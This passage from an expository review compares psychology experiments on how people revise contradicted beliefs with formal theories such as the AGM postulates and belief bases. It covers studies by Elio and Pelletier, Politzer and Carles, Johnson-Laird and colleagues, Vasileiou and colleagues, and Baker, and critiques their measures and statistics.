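| Problem designed around | Answer under that definition | Two answers offered | Four answers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalal | The news, plus "B is false" | 6% | 7% |
| Borgida | The news and nothing more | 78% | 43% |
| Satoh | The news and nothing more | 90% | 26% |
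| Weber | The news and nothing more | 88% | 30% |

When offered two answers, most students restated the new information, whichever definition that fit. The shares of students who did not restate it add up to 61% over the five problems, so at least 39% must have restated it every time. The article's text assigns exactly that pattern to Weber's definition, although its table gives Weber a different answer to the Borgida problem. Elio and Pelletier's statement that virtually nobody followed one definition through all five problems therefore needs qualification. However, they suspected that students were letting the new information replace their earlier beliefs. When they offered more answers and told students to consider both sets of information, far fewer restated the new information.

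Many students now marked statements as uncertain. In the Weber problem, 51% said they were uncertain about both A and B. Someone who believes only that at least one of the two is false is also uncertain about each, so this answer conflicts less with Weber's definition than it seems to. Elio and Pelletier suggest that students may have used it as shorthand for that belief. Shorthand can't explain the Dalal problem, where 30% marked everything except A as uncertain, although the new information included that C and D were false. Taken literally, those answers violate the success postulate.

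The best evidence that people weren't looking for the situation nearest to their starting beliefs comes from two problems with the same news: either A is false and B and C are true, or A is true and B and C are false. When students started from "all true", the first possibility was nearer, and 21% chose it. When they started from "all false", the second was nearer, but 23% still chose the first. Only 7% chose the second possibility in each problem. Students may just prefer situations in which more statements are true, though each of these percentages represents only three to ten people.

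### Different wordings of the same belief

The students in the first experiment had also worked on the "if and only if" and "either both or neither" problems from the previous section. Many failed to draw a conclusion that followed on those problems, which stated that the news didn't conflict with what the students knew. Elio and Pelletier (1994), in *The Effect of Syntactic Form on Simple Belief Revisions and Updates*, reported that students who read stories treated the two equivalent wordings differently, while those who read nonsense treated equivalent sets of beliefs alike.

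Here the wording of the old belief varied, so the result isn't quite a failure of extensionality, which concerns the wording of the news. AGM theory also rules out an effect of the old belief's wording, because equivalent sentences produce the same belief set and revision starts from that set. Belief bases can distinguish the two wordings, but they don't explain the effect here. If the news contradicts nothing, the base gains a sentence and the conclusion follows under either wording.

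### Some rules are easier to give up than others

Students can only take a rule about Pheeks on trust. Elio (1997), in *What to Believe When Inferences are Contradicted*, instead used rules about familiar causes and promises. She sorted the causal rules by how many disabling conditions people could think of, which are circumstances that prevent the effect even when the cause is present. Students could keep the rule, keep the fact, or be uncertain about both. Elio (1998), in *How to Disbelieve p->q*, asked 42 students whether they would disbelieve the rule or the fact in forward problems, with no option to be uncertain, and then asked how they would change the belief they chose. The table gives the results of both studies.

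| Kind of rule | Example | Kept the rule, 1997 | Rejected the rule, 1997 | Rejected the rule, 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause, few disabling conditions | If Joe cut his finger, then it bled | 54% | 26% | 57% |
| Cause, many disabling conditions | If John studies hard, he does well on the test | 43% | 33% | 74% |
| Promise | If Jeremy mows the lawn, the Robinsons will give him $15 | 25% | 52% | 84% |
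| Familiar definition | If a mineral is a diamond, it consists of compressed carbon | | | 39% |
| Unfamiliar definition | If a plant is an equisetum, it spreads by creeping root stems | | | 45% |

In both studies, people gave up promises most readily, then causal rules with many disabling conditions, then causal rules with few. But the rates differed greatly, with most students in the 1997 study keeping rules like "a cut finger bleeds" and most in the 1998 study rejecting them. Perhaps people reject a rule more readily when they know they can amend it. These figures don't support a general claim that people give up rules.

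People believed unfamiliar rules less. Elio wrote rules about invented tribes and asked 39 students to rate their belief in the rules and facts from 1 to 7 after the contradiction. On the forward problems, causal rules averaged 3.9 and the facts paired with them averaged 4.7. Rules that only predicted something, such as which village sends a woman to represent it, averaged 3.5, and their paired facts averaged 5.7.

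Elio thinks that people resolve a contradiction by imagining situations that would explain it. If you can easily think of ways John could study hard and still do badly, the rule seems like the belief to give up. This fits AGM well, because in AGM a rule's entrenchment depends on the most plausible situation in which it fails. Her results are some evidence of how people rank situations, which the AGM postulates don't specify.

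In the 1998 study, students who said they disbelieved a rule hardly ever meant that it was false. For causal rules, about nine in ten of the changes either weakened the rule to something like "usually" or added a condition, as in "If Joe cut his finger *and the cut was deep enough*, it bled." Only 1% called the rule wrong. Students mostly weakened definitions to "usually" rules as well. A few decided that Susan's boss had lied when he promised her a day off. Students who rejected the fact in a causal problem denied it (Joe didn't cut his finger), but with definitions they often doubted the observation (the mineral only looked like a diamond).

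Many people counted as rejecting the rule in the earlier experiments probably kept most of it. An AGM agent can give up the rule and keep a weaker one, such as "If Joe cut his finger and the cut was deep, it bled", because the weaker rule follows from the original and so was already in the belief set. A belief base that lists only the original rule contains no weaker version to keep. Neither theory can easily express a rule that usually holds.

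### Doubt and denial

Elio and Pelletier's students often chose to be uncertain, but none of the answer choices in the first two experiments let them doubt the rule while still accepting the fact. In 2000, the psychologist Kristien Dieussaert and colleagues in Leuven reported that people doubt a contradicted rule more often than they reject it, and that they tend to keep it if they were sure of it at first.

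In *Belief Revision and Uncertain Reasoning*, Politzer and Carles (2001) gave 80 business students in Paris a story about a space flight in which two people each supplied one of the premises. An indisputable fact then contradicted the conclusion. The students could deny either premise, doubt either premise, or write their own answer. They chose doubt 77.8% of the time and denial 16.6%. Of the 75 students whose answers were clear enough to compare, 63 chose doubt more often than denial, and 3 did the reverse.

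The students again blamed the rule more than the fact, by 37 to 21 in the forward problem and 48 to 15 in the backward one. But Politzer and Carles also used arguments without an "if". In "P or Q; not P; therefore Q", students blamed "P or Q" more than "not P", by 37 to 24. In an argument that began with "not both P and Q", they blamed that premise by 46 to 18. Neither premise is a law of nature or a summary of data. This counts against Elio and Pelletier's explanation, or at least shows that it is incomplete, since students preferred to blame the more complicated premise even when it wasn't a rule.

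The preference for doubt poses a problem for AGM theory. The theory allows an agent to suspend judgement, but not about the rule alone in the drink example. If you still believe that the drink contains sugar and now believe that it gave no energy, those beliefs imply that the rule is false, so merely doubting it violates closure. A student who doubts the rule but still believes the fact is easier to make sense of if belief comes in degrees. The student can then be fairly sure of the fact, less sure of the rule, and certain of neither.

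Politzer and Carles cite evidence that people's confidence in a rule carries over to the conclusions they draw from it. In an earlier study by Politzer and a colleague, people read that if somebody touches an object on display, a camera starts, and that the camera hadn't started. About 80% judged it true that nobody had touched anything, split evenly between "probably true" and "certainly true". When the problem added that the camera had power, "certainly true" became twice as common as "probably true", and when it ruled out any fault, three times as common. The logical form was the same each time. Politzer and Carles conclude that how strongly people hold on to a sentence depends more on its content and their prior confidence in it than on its form.

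People can lose confidence in a conclusion even if nothing contradicts it. In experiments that the psychologist Ruth Byrne published in 1989, people learned that if Mary meets her friend she will go to a play, and that she meets her friend. When they also learned that if Mary has enough money she will go to the play, many stopped concluding that she would go. Psychologists call this suppression. It may not violate preservation, even though the extra rule is consistent with everything else, because most listeners would take the remark about money as a hint that Mary may not have any, which is more than the sentence states. *Suppression and Belief Revision, Two Sides of the Same Coin?* (Dieussaert, De Neys and Schaeken, 2005) compares three kinds of experiment in which disabling conditions had already been found to affect reasoning.

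In all the revision experiments above, researchers told participants to accept the new information. Elio and Pelletier cite a large literature on people who reject, ignore or reinterpret evidence against their beliefs, and say that their own work starts after any such reluctance has been overcome. The volunteers also had no stake in the beliefs they gave up. Elio and Pelletier suspect that people would defend a rule harder if they had worked it out for themselves. They mention an older study by the psychologist Peter Wason, whose participants kept their own conclusions about how to test a rule even after seeing facts that contradicted them.

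### Does confidence explain the choice?

If people give up whichever belief they were less sure of, their confidence beforehand should predict their choice. Elio's ratings fit this prediction. Before any contradiction, people rated their confidence in causal rules with few disabling conditions and few alternative causes at 6.4 out of 7, and in promises at 4.3. After the contradiction, they still trusted the causal rules most and the promises least.

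In 2003, Uri Hasson and Philip Johnson-Laird argued that believability can't explain which belief people give up. Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models holds that people reason by picturing situations, and that for "if p then q" they at first picture only the one in which both p and q are true. Elio and Pelletier had already applied this idea to the forward problem. You picture a cave with a Pheek and water. The news that there is no water conflicts with that picture but not with the Pheek, so the rule seems to be at fault. Hasson and Johnson-Laird add that people sometimes draw a conclusion from the news and the rule, notice that it conflicts with the fact, and reject the fact. On this account, a person may give up a belief only because it seems inconsistent with the news, however plausible the belief was.

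In the backward problem, people can keep the rule and reject the fact. A ruin with a force field must have Pylons, so the report that this one has none must be wrong. Among Elio and Pelletier's students, only 17% of those who read stories and 33% of those who read nonsense rejected the fact.

Hasson and Johnson-Laird's second experiment supports their view better. Students were much more likely to become unsure of both beliefs in the backward problem than in the forward one. Confidence in the content can't explain that difference, because nobody has prior opinions about whether Lexes with a P have an R. Elio could reply that the accompanying fact may change how far people trust the rule. For example, hearing that a ruin has no Pylons might make people wonder about the rule that ruins with force fields have them. Her ratings can't settle this, because she collected them for each rule on its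 own. She would have needed to ask again after people had read the fact and before they read the news.

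## Experiments on explaining a contradiction

In the experiments so far, people faced a contradiction and chose which belief to drop. In daily life they usually want to know what happened. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) gives the example of a friend who leaves you outside a café while he fetches the car. He should be back in ten minutes, but after twenty he hasn't returned. You could restore consistency by giving up the belief that he went for the car, or the belief that the trip takes ten minutes. Neither would help you decide whether to wait, phone him or go and look. You need an explanation for that, and once you have one (the car won't start, say), you also know which belief was wrong.

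According to the explanatory hypothesis, people who face a contradiction generally work out how it arose and then change their beliefs to fit the explanation, even if consistency requires fewer changes. This is called explanation-based revision. Elio made a similar suggestion, that people imagine situations that would account for a contradiction. Defenders of the explanatory hypothesis contrast it with what they call minimalism, the view that people change their beliefs as little as they can. They trace minimalism to the philosopher and psychologist William James.

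### The theory in three steps

*Reasoning from inconsistency to consistency* (Johnson-Laird, Girotto and Legrenzi, 2004) gives the fullest statement of the theory, which builds on Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models. A computer program carries out the theory's steps.

1. The reasoner tries to picture a single situation in which everything they have been told is true. If they can't, they conclude that the statements are inconsistent.
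2. If the conflict comes from an undeniable fact, the reasoner gives up any statement that stands out as doubtful or that the fact directly contradicts. Failing that, they give up the statement whose picture doesn't match the fact.
3. The reasoner uses their knowledge of causes to explain how the conflict came about.

In the sugary drink example, the mismatch is evidence against the rule, as Elio and Pelletier had already suggested for the cave example. You then look for a reason the rule failed, such as too little sugar.

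The mismatch step can also produce the opposite answer. Dieussaert and Schaeken (2005), in *Reasoning from inconsistency*, note that a more thorough reasoner would picture every situation the rule allows. One of those has no sugar and no energy, which matches the news, so this reasoner keeps the rule and rejects the fact. Experimenters can't observe how thoroughly a participant has pictured a rule, so the theory can explain either choice once it is known. The theory does suggest that people should reject the rule more often in forward problems than in backward ones. Dieussaert and Schaeken report this pattern in most studies, but the opposite pattern in Politzer and Carles's experiment and two others. The share of people who revised the rule ranged from 3% to 84% across the studies they reviewed.

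If explanation comes last, as this version of the theory holds, it plays no part in choosing which belief to give up. The same research group later put explanation first. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *Cognitive changes from explanations*, reasoned that if revision follows from explanation, people who already have an explanation in mind should be quicker to modify the statements. Two experiments confirmed this prediction. But someone who has just worked out why a drink failed to give energy already knows what to change, which would make them faster anyway. The result shows that an explanation helps, but not that people look for one before revising when nobody has asked them to.

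### Explaining instead of denying

People are very good at producing explanations on request. Johnson-Laird describes an experiment in which experimenters paired sentences at random from different stories and asked participants what was going on. Participants managed an explanation on most trials. For example, when one pair said that Celia went to a shop that sold televisions and that she had just had her ears pierced, one participant suggested that her earrings were picking up broadcasts. So an explanation given in answer to "why?" is weak evidence that the person would have looked for one unasked.

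The viper problem avoids this difficulty. *Domino effects in causal contradictions* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2015) describes a 2011 study in which participants read that if a viper bites a person, that person dies, and that someone was bitten but did not die. The only question was "What follows?" Participants answered that the victim had received an antidote or had been wearing heavy clothing. When they later compared these explanations with two blunter answers, that a viper's bite is not always deadly and that the viper had not bitten the person, they preferred the explanations.

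The antidote explanation undermines the rule and the clothing explanation undermines the fact, and the list also included a plain denial of each. The preference for explanations therefore isn't just the familiar preference for giving up the rule. It may be partly a preference for saying something new, though. Anyone told that a person survived a viper's bite already knows that such bites aren't always deadly, and Johnson-Laird himself holds that people avoid conclusions that only repeat what they were told.

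*Temporal explanations help resolve temporal conflicts* (Kelly and Khemlani, 2021) found that the preference depends on which answers are available. In one of its problems about time, participants were told that a concert ran from 9 to 11 pm, that Ruthie arrived at 11:30, and that she attended the concert. They could choose an explanation (the concert started two hours late), a refutation (Ruthie did not attend) or "nothing follows". They chose the explanation 82% of the time and the refutation 10%. But the refutation denied what the experimenters had just presented as a discovered fact, so the success postulate would have kept an AGM agent from choosing it too.

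In the next experiment, both answers concerned the schedule. A pottery class was due to end at 8, but Matteo arrived at 9 and still attended it. The explanation, that the teacher had delayed the start, was chosen by 37% of people, and the refutation, that the class had not ended at 8, by 50%. This difference could have been due to chance. At least for conflicts about time, people chose a plain correction about as often as an explanation, provided it corrected the right statement.

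Explanations also tend to contain more than they need to. Johnson-Laird's example is a gun that didn't fire although someone pulled the trigger. Participants typically said that someone had emptied the gun and there were no bullets in it, which gives a cause and its effect. *The evaluation of diagnostic explanations for inconsistencies* (Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird, 2005) reports two experiments in which people rated such a pair as more probable than the cause alone, and the cause alone as more probable than the effect alone. More than 500 of Italy's best school graduates also ranked the pair highest.

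If these ratings are judgements of probability, they are mistakes. "Someone emptied the gun and there are no bullets in it" can't be more probable than "there are no bullets in the gun", because the second statement is true whenever the first is. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Legrenzi and Johnson-Laird add that it violates minimal change, but a rating isn't a change of belief. Some participants may have been rating how well each statement explained the misfire.

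A person who comes to believe that the gun was empty breaks none of the AGM postulates, because no consistent response to a single contradiction can break them. This response is harder to model with belief bases, because revision adds only the new information to the base. Unless the base already included "if the gun didn't fire, it was empty", the agent learns that the gun didn't fire but not why.

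### Which belief the explanation blames

In 2009 Johnson-Laird and a colleague published four experiments that compared the explanatory hypothesis with minimalism. In the first, 20 employees of an American testing company read statements from different speakers, followed by a fact, and explained in writing what was going on. Some problems had one rule, like the sugar problem. Others had two rules with the same condition, such as: if you follow this diet, you lose weight; if you follow this diet, you have a good supply of iron; John followed this diet. Participants then learned either that John did not lose weight, or that he neither lost weight nor had a good supply of iron.

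Vasileiou and colleagues repeated the experiment with 62 people recruited online, each of whom explained nine contradictions on similar topics. The table shows how often explanations in each experiment implied that a rule was wrong and how often they implied that the fact was wrong.

| Problem | 2009: rule | 2009: fact | Vasileiou and colleagues: rule | Vasileiou and colleagues: fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
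| One rule | 72% | 14% | 82% | 18% |
| Two rules, news contradicts one | 78% | 15% | 87% | 13% |
| Two rules, news contradicts both | 63% | 30% | 81% | 19% |

(The 2009 percentages don't add up to 100 because they include answers that blamed neither. Vasileiou and colleagues left out the 11% of answers that they couldn't classify.)

In the 2009 experiments, minimalism meant keeping as many inferences as possible. On that reading, people should blame the fact, since a rule supports inferences about many cases. They should blame the fact least when a second, uncontradicted rule also depends on it, and most when the news contradicts both rules. People mostly blamed a rule in every kind of problem, and the second rule made no difference unless the news contradicted it too. Blame for the fact doubled when the news contradicted both rules, but the explanatory hypothesis also implies this, because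 it is hard to think of one thing that would stop a diet from working in two ways and easy to suppose that John never followed it. In the later experiment, people blamed the fact about as often with two contradicted rules as with one. Perhaps those problems were easier to explain, since a wet match, for instance, gives neither light nor smoke.

Vasileiou and colleagues classify 83% of the revisions in this experiment as non-minimal because they count a change to a rule as non-minimal and a change to a fact as minimal. This depends on a measure that counts changing a rule as a bigger change than changing a fact, and other measures give the opposite answer or a tie. The 83% is therefore evidence of which belief people blame, but not of whether they change more than they must.

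The experiment is solid evidence about what people blame for a contradiction. The participants wrote their own answers, so a short answer sheet can't have pushed them towards blaming the rule, as it may have done in Elio and Pelletier's first experiment. The wording of the questions may have had some effect, since "Why does the drink not give you energy?" invites a story about something that got in the way. But one of the nine questions, as printed, mistakenly asked why sales had not gone up when the speakers had said that they had, which can only have encouraged people to reject the fact. The published p-value, about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁰, is far too small. Even if all 62 people had leaned the same way, a test that counted each person once could not have given a p-value below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the calculation must have treated several answers from one person as independent. The percentages are so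 lopsided, though, that the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact p-value.

People also rarely abandoned a rule they blamed. In the 2009 experiment, only 5% of the explanations simply denied the rule, while 35% described a disabling condition and 27% said that the rule's condition wasn't always enough to bring about the result. Someone who decides that John lost no weight because he never exercised still expects the diet to work for people who do exercise. This agrees with Elio's 1998 finding that people usually amend the rules they say they disbelieve.

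### What happens to the rule afterwards

If explanations change beliefs, they should also affect later tasks that don't ask for an explanation. *Hidden conflicts* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) reports five studies that test this. People found an inconsistency between statements harder to detect after they had explained it. People who had instead judged which of the events was more surprising showed no such effect, though they had thought about the same kind of statements. One study ruled out that participants were giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. In another, the same people did both tasks and the effect remained.

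Khemlani and Johnson-Laird propose that the explanation led people to reinterpret the rule as one that holds by default, that is, unless something interferes. "Viper bites kill, unless something interferes" is consistent with someone surviving a bite. Participants who now understand the rule this way are therefore right to see no conflict, and their answer is wrong only for the rule as written.

Of the evidence for the hypothesis, this is the most direct test of whether explaining causes belief change, because the comparison groups differed in whether they explained. But *Explanatory reasoning*, a summary by the same research group, warns that a plausible explanation can hide an inconsistency even if the explanation is false. The person who thought of the antidote had no evidence that there was one, and if they stop noticing the conflict, they lose their reason to check.

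### Doubt that spreads

The second of the 2009 experiments tested whether people give up more beliefs than a contradiction requires. Its participants, 31 Princeton students, learned that John had followed the diet but had not lost weight. They explained why, then said whether he had a good supply of iron.

| Answer about the iron | Explanation blamed the rule about weight | Explanation blamed the fact |
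|---|---|---|
| Yes | 27% | 4% |
| Maybe | 27% | 10% |
| No | 4% | 26% |

The published conclusion is that 84% of the answers violated minimal change. That figure includes everyone who blamed the rule (58%), plus those who blamed the fact and then denied that John had enough iron (26%). Random answers would have counted as violations two thirds of the time, and the 84% was reliably above that. But nearly half of those who blamed the rule about weight still believed that John had enough iron. They changed one belief and left the rest alone, which is a violation only if one assumes that rules are worth more than facts.

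The people who blamed the fact are harder to judge. If John never followed the diet, the reason to expect him to have enough iron is gone, so an agent whose belief base lists only the three starting statements would answer "maybe". Most of this group answered "no". That doesn't follow logically, but it makes sense if they took the speaker to mean that John would get enough iron only by following the diet, as people often do with an "if" in conversation.

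That leaves the 31% who blamed the rule about weight and still doubted or denied that John had enough iron. They had no logical reason to do so, because the fact and the rule about iron still implied that he had enough. Neither the choice of measure nor a generous reading of "if" explains this result. The explanatory hypothesis does, since whatever stopped the diet from affecting John's weight (an illness, for example) might also have stopped it from supplying iron.

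The students also answered half the problems without explaining anything first. In the first half of the session, those who had not explained the contradiction denied the second conclusion 44% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had. The denials therefore don't depend on being asked to explain. If anything, explaining made people more cautious, and they answered "maybe" more often.

A third experiment, with 40 students at Plymouth, addressed the possibility that people had never drawn the conclusion about iron. Participants wrote down what followed from the statements before they turned the page and read the contradiction. They still rejected the second conclusion 51% of the time and accepted it 15% of the time, and 91% of the answers counted as violations. When the news agreed with their expectations, they rejected the conclusion only 1% of the time.

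But the question had changed from whether John had enough iron to whether that conclusion followed. Someone who now thinks that John didn't follow the diet is correct to answer "no". People who had blamed the fact gave about three quarters of the rejections. As before, the informative answers came from people who blamed the rule about weight. These made up 52% of the total, and 37% of the total came from people who both blamed that rule and refused to accept the conclusion from the other one.

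The fourth experiment is the neatest because nobody asked the participants for an explanation. Each problem had one rule with few disabling conditions and one with many. For example, one rule was "If the television is on, it uses energy", which hardly anything can prevent. The other was "If the television is on, there is a picture on the screen", which many things can prevent. A speaker said that the television was on. One group learned that there was no picture, and accepted in 57% of their answers that the television had used energy. The other group learned that it had used no energy, and accepted in only 21% of their answers that there was a picture.

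If people kept every belief the news didn't contradict, the two groups would have accepted the remaining conclusion equally often. Ordinary knowledge about televisions is enough to explain why they didn't. A blank screen could mean a fault, but a television that uses no energy is almost certainly off, and a television without power can't show a picture. An AGM agent with a sensible plausibility ordering would give the same answers. The experiment therefore counts against any measure based only on the sentences participants read, but not against AGM.

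### Falling dominoes

In the diet problems, people had to infer the iron, whereas Khemlani and Johnson-Laird's domino studies of 2015 stated every event. In the first study, 32 people recruited online read short sequences of events, such as David putting a book on the shelf, the shelf collapsing and the vase breaking. A further sentence then contradicted one of the three ("In fact, David did not put a book on the shelf"). Participants answered yes or no to a question about whether one of the events had happened. For comparison, they also read sequences of unrelated events, such as a creak in a closet, a dripping faucet and lawn sprinklers starting. The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

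| Sequence and event asked about | News denied event 1 | News denied event 2 | News denied event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain, event 1 | | 84% | 85% |
| Causal chain, event 2 | 21% | | 77% |
| Causal chain, event 3 | 30% | 26% | |
| Unrelated, event 1 | | 86% | 83% |
| Unrelated, event 2 | 80% | | 85% |
| Unrelated, event 3 | 100% | 73% | |

Khemlani and Johnson-Laird report that, in causal chains, people accepted the remaining events on average 25% of the time when the news denied the first event, 55% when it denied the second and 83% when it denied the third. For unrelated events, the averages were between 79% and 89%. The rise from 25% to 83% mostly reflects which events were left to ask about. When the news denied the first event, both remaining events came later in the chain, and when it denied the third, both came earlier. People accepted events after the denied one between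 21% and 30% of the time and events before it between 77% and 85% of the time, whichever event the news denied.

A second study, with 20 people, left out the strange questions about events the news had just denied, and found the same pattern. People accepted 49% of the remaining events in causal chains and 94% of those in unrelated sequences.

The news doesn't contradict the collapse of the shelf, since shelves can collapse without David's involvement. A person whose belief base consists of the three sentences should drop only the first. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird conclude that people make larger changes than they need to, which is true if we count the sentences changed.

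These changes may be reasonable. Suppose a shelf collapses 20% of the time when somebody puts a heavy book on it and 1% of the time otherwise, and people are twenty times as likely to tell you that a shelf collapsed if it did. If you believe that David put the book there, you should be about 83% sure of the collapse when you hear of it. If you learn that he didn't, the same report should leave you only about 17% sure. The numbers are invented, but any numbers that make a collapse much more likely with a book than without one will have a similar effect, so someone who loses confidence in the collapse is reasoning in line with probability theory.

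The third study fits this reading well. It asked 24 people to rate how likely each remaining event was, from −3 (very unlikely) to +3 (very likely). When participants were told that an event in a causal chain had not happened, their average ratings for later events were between −1.92 and −1.46. They also gave earlier events in the chain lower ratings, from −0.04 to 0.42, compared with 1.38 to 1.75 for events in unrelated sequences. A probabilistic reasoner should lower the ratings of both later and earlier events. If the vase didn't break, for example, that is some evidence that the shelf didn't collapse. The yes-or-no questions had mostly hidden the effect on earlier events, because a person who is a little less sure still answers yes.

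In the unrelated sequences, people still believed the statement about the faucet after learning that there had been no creak. This rules out the explanation that participants stop trusting a speaker altogether after one error. The studies don't establish how participants thought the speaker knew about the events. If somebody had seen the broken shelf, learning that David never touched it should barely weaken the belief that it collapsed. If the speaker was guessing the later events from the first one, participants should stop believing those too. Pacuit and colleagues' coin example raises the same problem, because a suspected connection between two reports makes it reasonable to doubt both. An experimenter could settle the question by telling some participants that a witness had reported each event separately. If those participants still stopped believing the later events, probability theory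 would be a much weaker defence of their reasoning.

### When the experimenter supplies the explanation

In their second and third experiments, Vasileiou and colleagues gave people an explanation along with the contradiction. The 60 participants in the second saw the same nine problems as before, each with an explanation based on a disabling condition that people in the first experiment had thought of. In the problem about the drink, they read that a sugary drink may not provide energy to a person with a metabolic disorder. The experimenters told participants that the explanations came from a trustworthy source, and participants then wrote whether they would keep, discard or alter each statement. Non-minimal revisions made up 86% of the total.

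Here "non-minimal" again covers any change to a rule, but the explanation is a larger problem. According to the explanation, sugary drinks don't always give energy, which contradicts the rule. Somebody who accepts it has to change the rule, and rejecting the claim that the drink contains sugar would not remove that conflict. If we count the explanation as part of the new information, changing the rule is the smallest change possible. All nine explanations contradicted a rule in this way. None was that the label was wrong or that John had lied about his diet. The experiment shows that people who receive a trustworthy explanation mostly believe it.

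The third experiment replaced the rules with particular cases, so the answers no longer depended on whether a rule counts for more than a fact. In one problem, another 60 people read that orange juice and cola both contained sugar. They also read four conditionals, one for each drink with each of two people, Tom and Sarah, such as "if orange juice contains sugar, it gives Tom energy." Then they learned that the orange juice had not given Tom energy, and read the explanation about metabolic disorders. Problems based on two rules had eight conditionals each. Vasileiou and colleagues counted every statement that a person discarded or altered, and called an answer non-minimal if it changed more than one statement, or more than two where the new information contradicted two conditionals.

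| Problem | Changes that sufficed | Most that a belief base allows | Average number of changes | Non-minimal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 1 | 2 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two rules, news contradicts one | 1 | 2 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two rules, news contradicts both | 2 | 3 | 3.81 | 64% |

Overall, 67% of the answers were non-minimal. The column for belief bases applies Hansson's limit on what an agent may drop. In the example of Tom's orange juice, only one conditional and one fact help to imply that he got energy, so Hansson's limit lets an agent drop both, although Vasileiou and colleagues would count that answer as non-minimal. The averages are higher than even this limit, so some people must have changed statements that had nothing to do with the contradiction. That result doesn't depend on assuming that rules are more valuable than facts or that people should drop as little as possible.

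This does depend on leaving out the explanation. If Tom's orange juice gave him no energy because he has a metabolic disorder, his cola won't either. That makes two changes, close to the average of 2.14. If the Browns didn't complain about the loud rock music because they were away on holiday, they won't have complained about the electronic music, and neither kind will have interrupted their conversations. That makes four changes. But an explanation that one match was wet gives no reason to doubt any other match. We can't tell from an average which statements people changed, but the totals are about what we would expect if people accepted each explanation and worked out its consequences.

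Vasileiou and colleagues interpret their results as showing that people prefer explanation-based revision. They suggest that this preference may be fundamental to human reasoning, and conclude that AI systems that model people should allow for it. In the third experiment, people did make changes that the new information alone didn't require. But the experiment had no group that read about Tom and his orange juice without being told anything about metabolic disorders, so it doesn't show that people make such changes unprompted.

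## Surveys that ask people to judge the postulates

In the experiments described so far, people changed their beliefs and researchers worked out which principles fitted the changes. Researchers can also ask people whether the postulates seem right. Few people could judge a postulate written as K ∗ p ⊆ K + p, so researchers first have to translate it into sentences about everyday things. Computer scientists at the University of Cape Town did this in two rounds of surveys on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks.

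### The first survey

In the first round, Baker, Denny and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Defeasible Reasoning*, asked 40 people yes-or-no questions about all eight revision postulates. They kept answers only from the 30 who passed a check of their attention and English reading. Some questions told a story, such as one about acrobats or a bag of stationery, and others used only letters. A postulate passed if at least half the answers matched the ones the postulates imply, in both the story and letter versions.

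| Postulate | Hits, story | Hits, letters |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | 100% | 53% |
| Success | 90% | 77% |
| Preservation | 50% | 57% |
| Consistency | 50% | 37% |
| Inclusion | 23% | 60% |
| Subexpansion | 77% | 40% |
| Superexpansion | 38% | 37% |
| Extensionality | 27% | 40% |

Closure, success and preservation passed, but random answers would also score about 50%. With 30 answers, a postulate needs at least 21 hits (70%) to make luck an unlikely explanation, and only success reaches that in both versions. Inclusion and extensionality did so badly in the stories that luck is also an unlikely explanation for their scores, so people either disagreed with those postulates or misread those stories.

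A companion survey, also with 30 usable answers, covered update, in which beliefs change because the world has changed. When update's version of extensionality was tested in a story, 67% of people answered in line with it, and 77% agreed with it when it was stated in general terms. There is no obvious reason for people to think that wording matters when they correct a mistake but not when they record a change, so the two surveys' results probably differ more because of the questions than because of people's opinions.

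### Rating the two halves of a postulate

Baker (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation for Patterns of Belief Change in Human Reasoning*, changed the method for the second round. Each postulate can be written as "if this, then that". He translated the premise and the conclusion separately, and people rated each from 1 (implausible) to 10 (extremely plausible) without seeing them joined by an "if". A rating above 5 counted as acceptance, and anyone who accepted the premise but rejected the conclusion had violated the postulate.

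For inclusion, the translation went like this:

1. The postulate is K ∗ p ⊆ K + p.
2. As a conditional, it becomes "if q follows from K ∗ p, then q follows from K + p".
3. Baker replaced p with "Jacob B is a truck driver" and q with "Jacob B does drive at night".
4. For the premise, people rated the claim that Jacob's driving at night follows from *revising* K with the news that he is a truck driver.
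5. For the conclusion, they rated the same claim with "expanding" in place of "revising".

A glossary explained K, revision and expansion, but the questions didn't list anything that K contained. The news about Jacob didn't contradict anything people had read. Without a contradiction, AGM revision is just expansion, so the two claims differ only in a technical term. A participant who ignored the term and considered only whether truck drivers drive at night would rate both claims alike and appear to obey inclusion. The other revision questions didn't include a contradiction either, so the survey left out the cases that make revision difficult.

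Fifty people began the revision survey and 35 finished both parts. The table shows how many of the 35 accepted each half. Closure has two rows because Baker tested it separately for the original and the revised beliefs.

| Postulate | Both halves | Premise only | Conclusion only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closure, original beliefs | 31 | 4 | not asked | not asked |
| Closure, revised beliefs | 34 | 1 | not asked | not asked |
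| Success | 30 | 5 | not asked | not asked |
| Inclusion | 31 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Preservation | 26 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Consistency | 32 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Superexpansion | 31 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Subexpansion | 28 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Extensionality | 4 | 9 | 5 | 17 |

Most people accepted both halves of every postulate except extensionality. One entry in the table is 9 where the dissertation prints 19. Nine must be right, because 19 makes the row add up to 45 people instead of 35, and 9 also fits the reported correlation for that postulate and the reported total of violations.

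The nine violations are no evidence against extensionality, because the question was faulty. Its premise equated the statement that a man called Noel is strong if he is a firefighter with the statement that he is either strong or not a firefighter. Logicians treat these as equivalent, but 22 of the 35 people didn't. According to the first part of the conclusion, if we learn that Noel is a strong firefighter, it follows that he saves lives. But that news is neither of the statements in the premise. According to the second part, the same follows if we learn that he is either strong or not a firefighter, which gives little reason to think he saves lives.

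The scoring was also wrong. Extensionality requires only that people draw the same conclusions from both pieces of news, but Baker counted the conclusion as accepted only if they agreed with both parts. Someone who thought that neither piece of news showed that Noel saves lives was therefore counted as breaking the postulate, even though they had obeyed it. Baker suggests that people had trouble recognising equivalent sentences. Elio and Pelletier's work on wording makes that plausible, but this question can't confirm it.

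### What the significance tests measure

Baker also tested whether people who accepted a premise were more likely than others to accept the conclusion. He used the phi coefficient, a correlation for yes-or-no answers:

φ = (AD − BC) / √((A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D))

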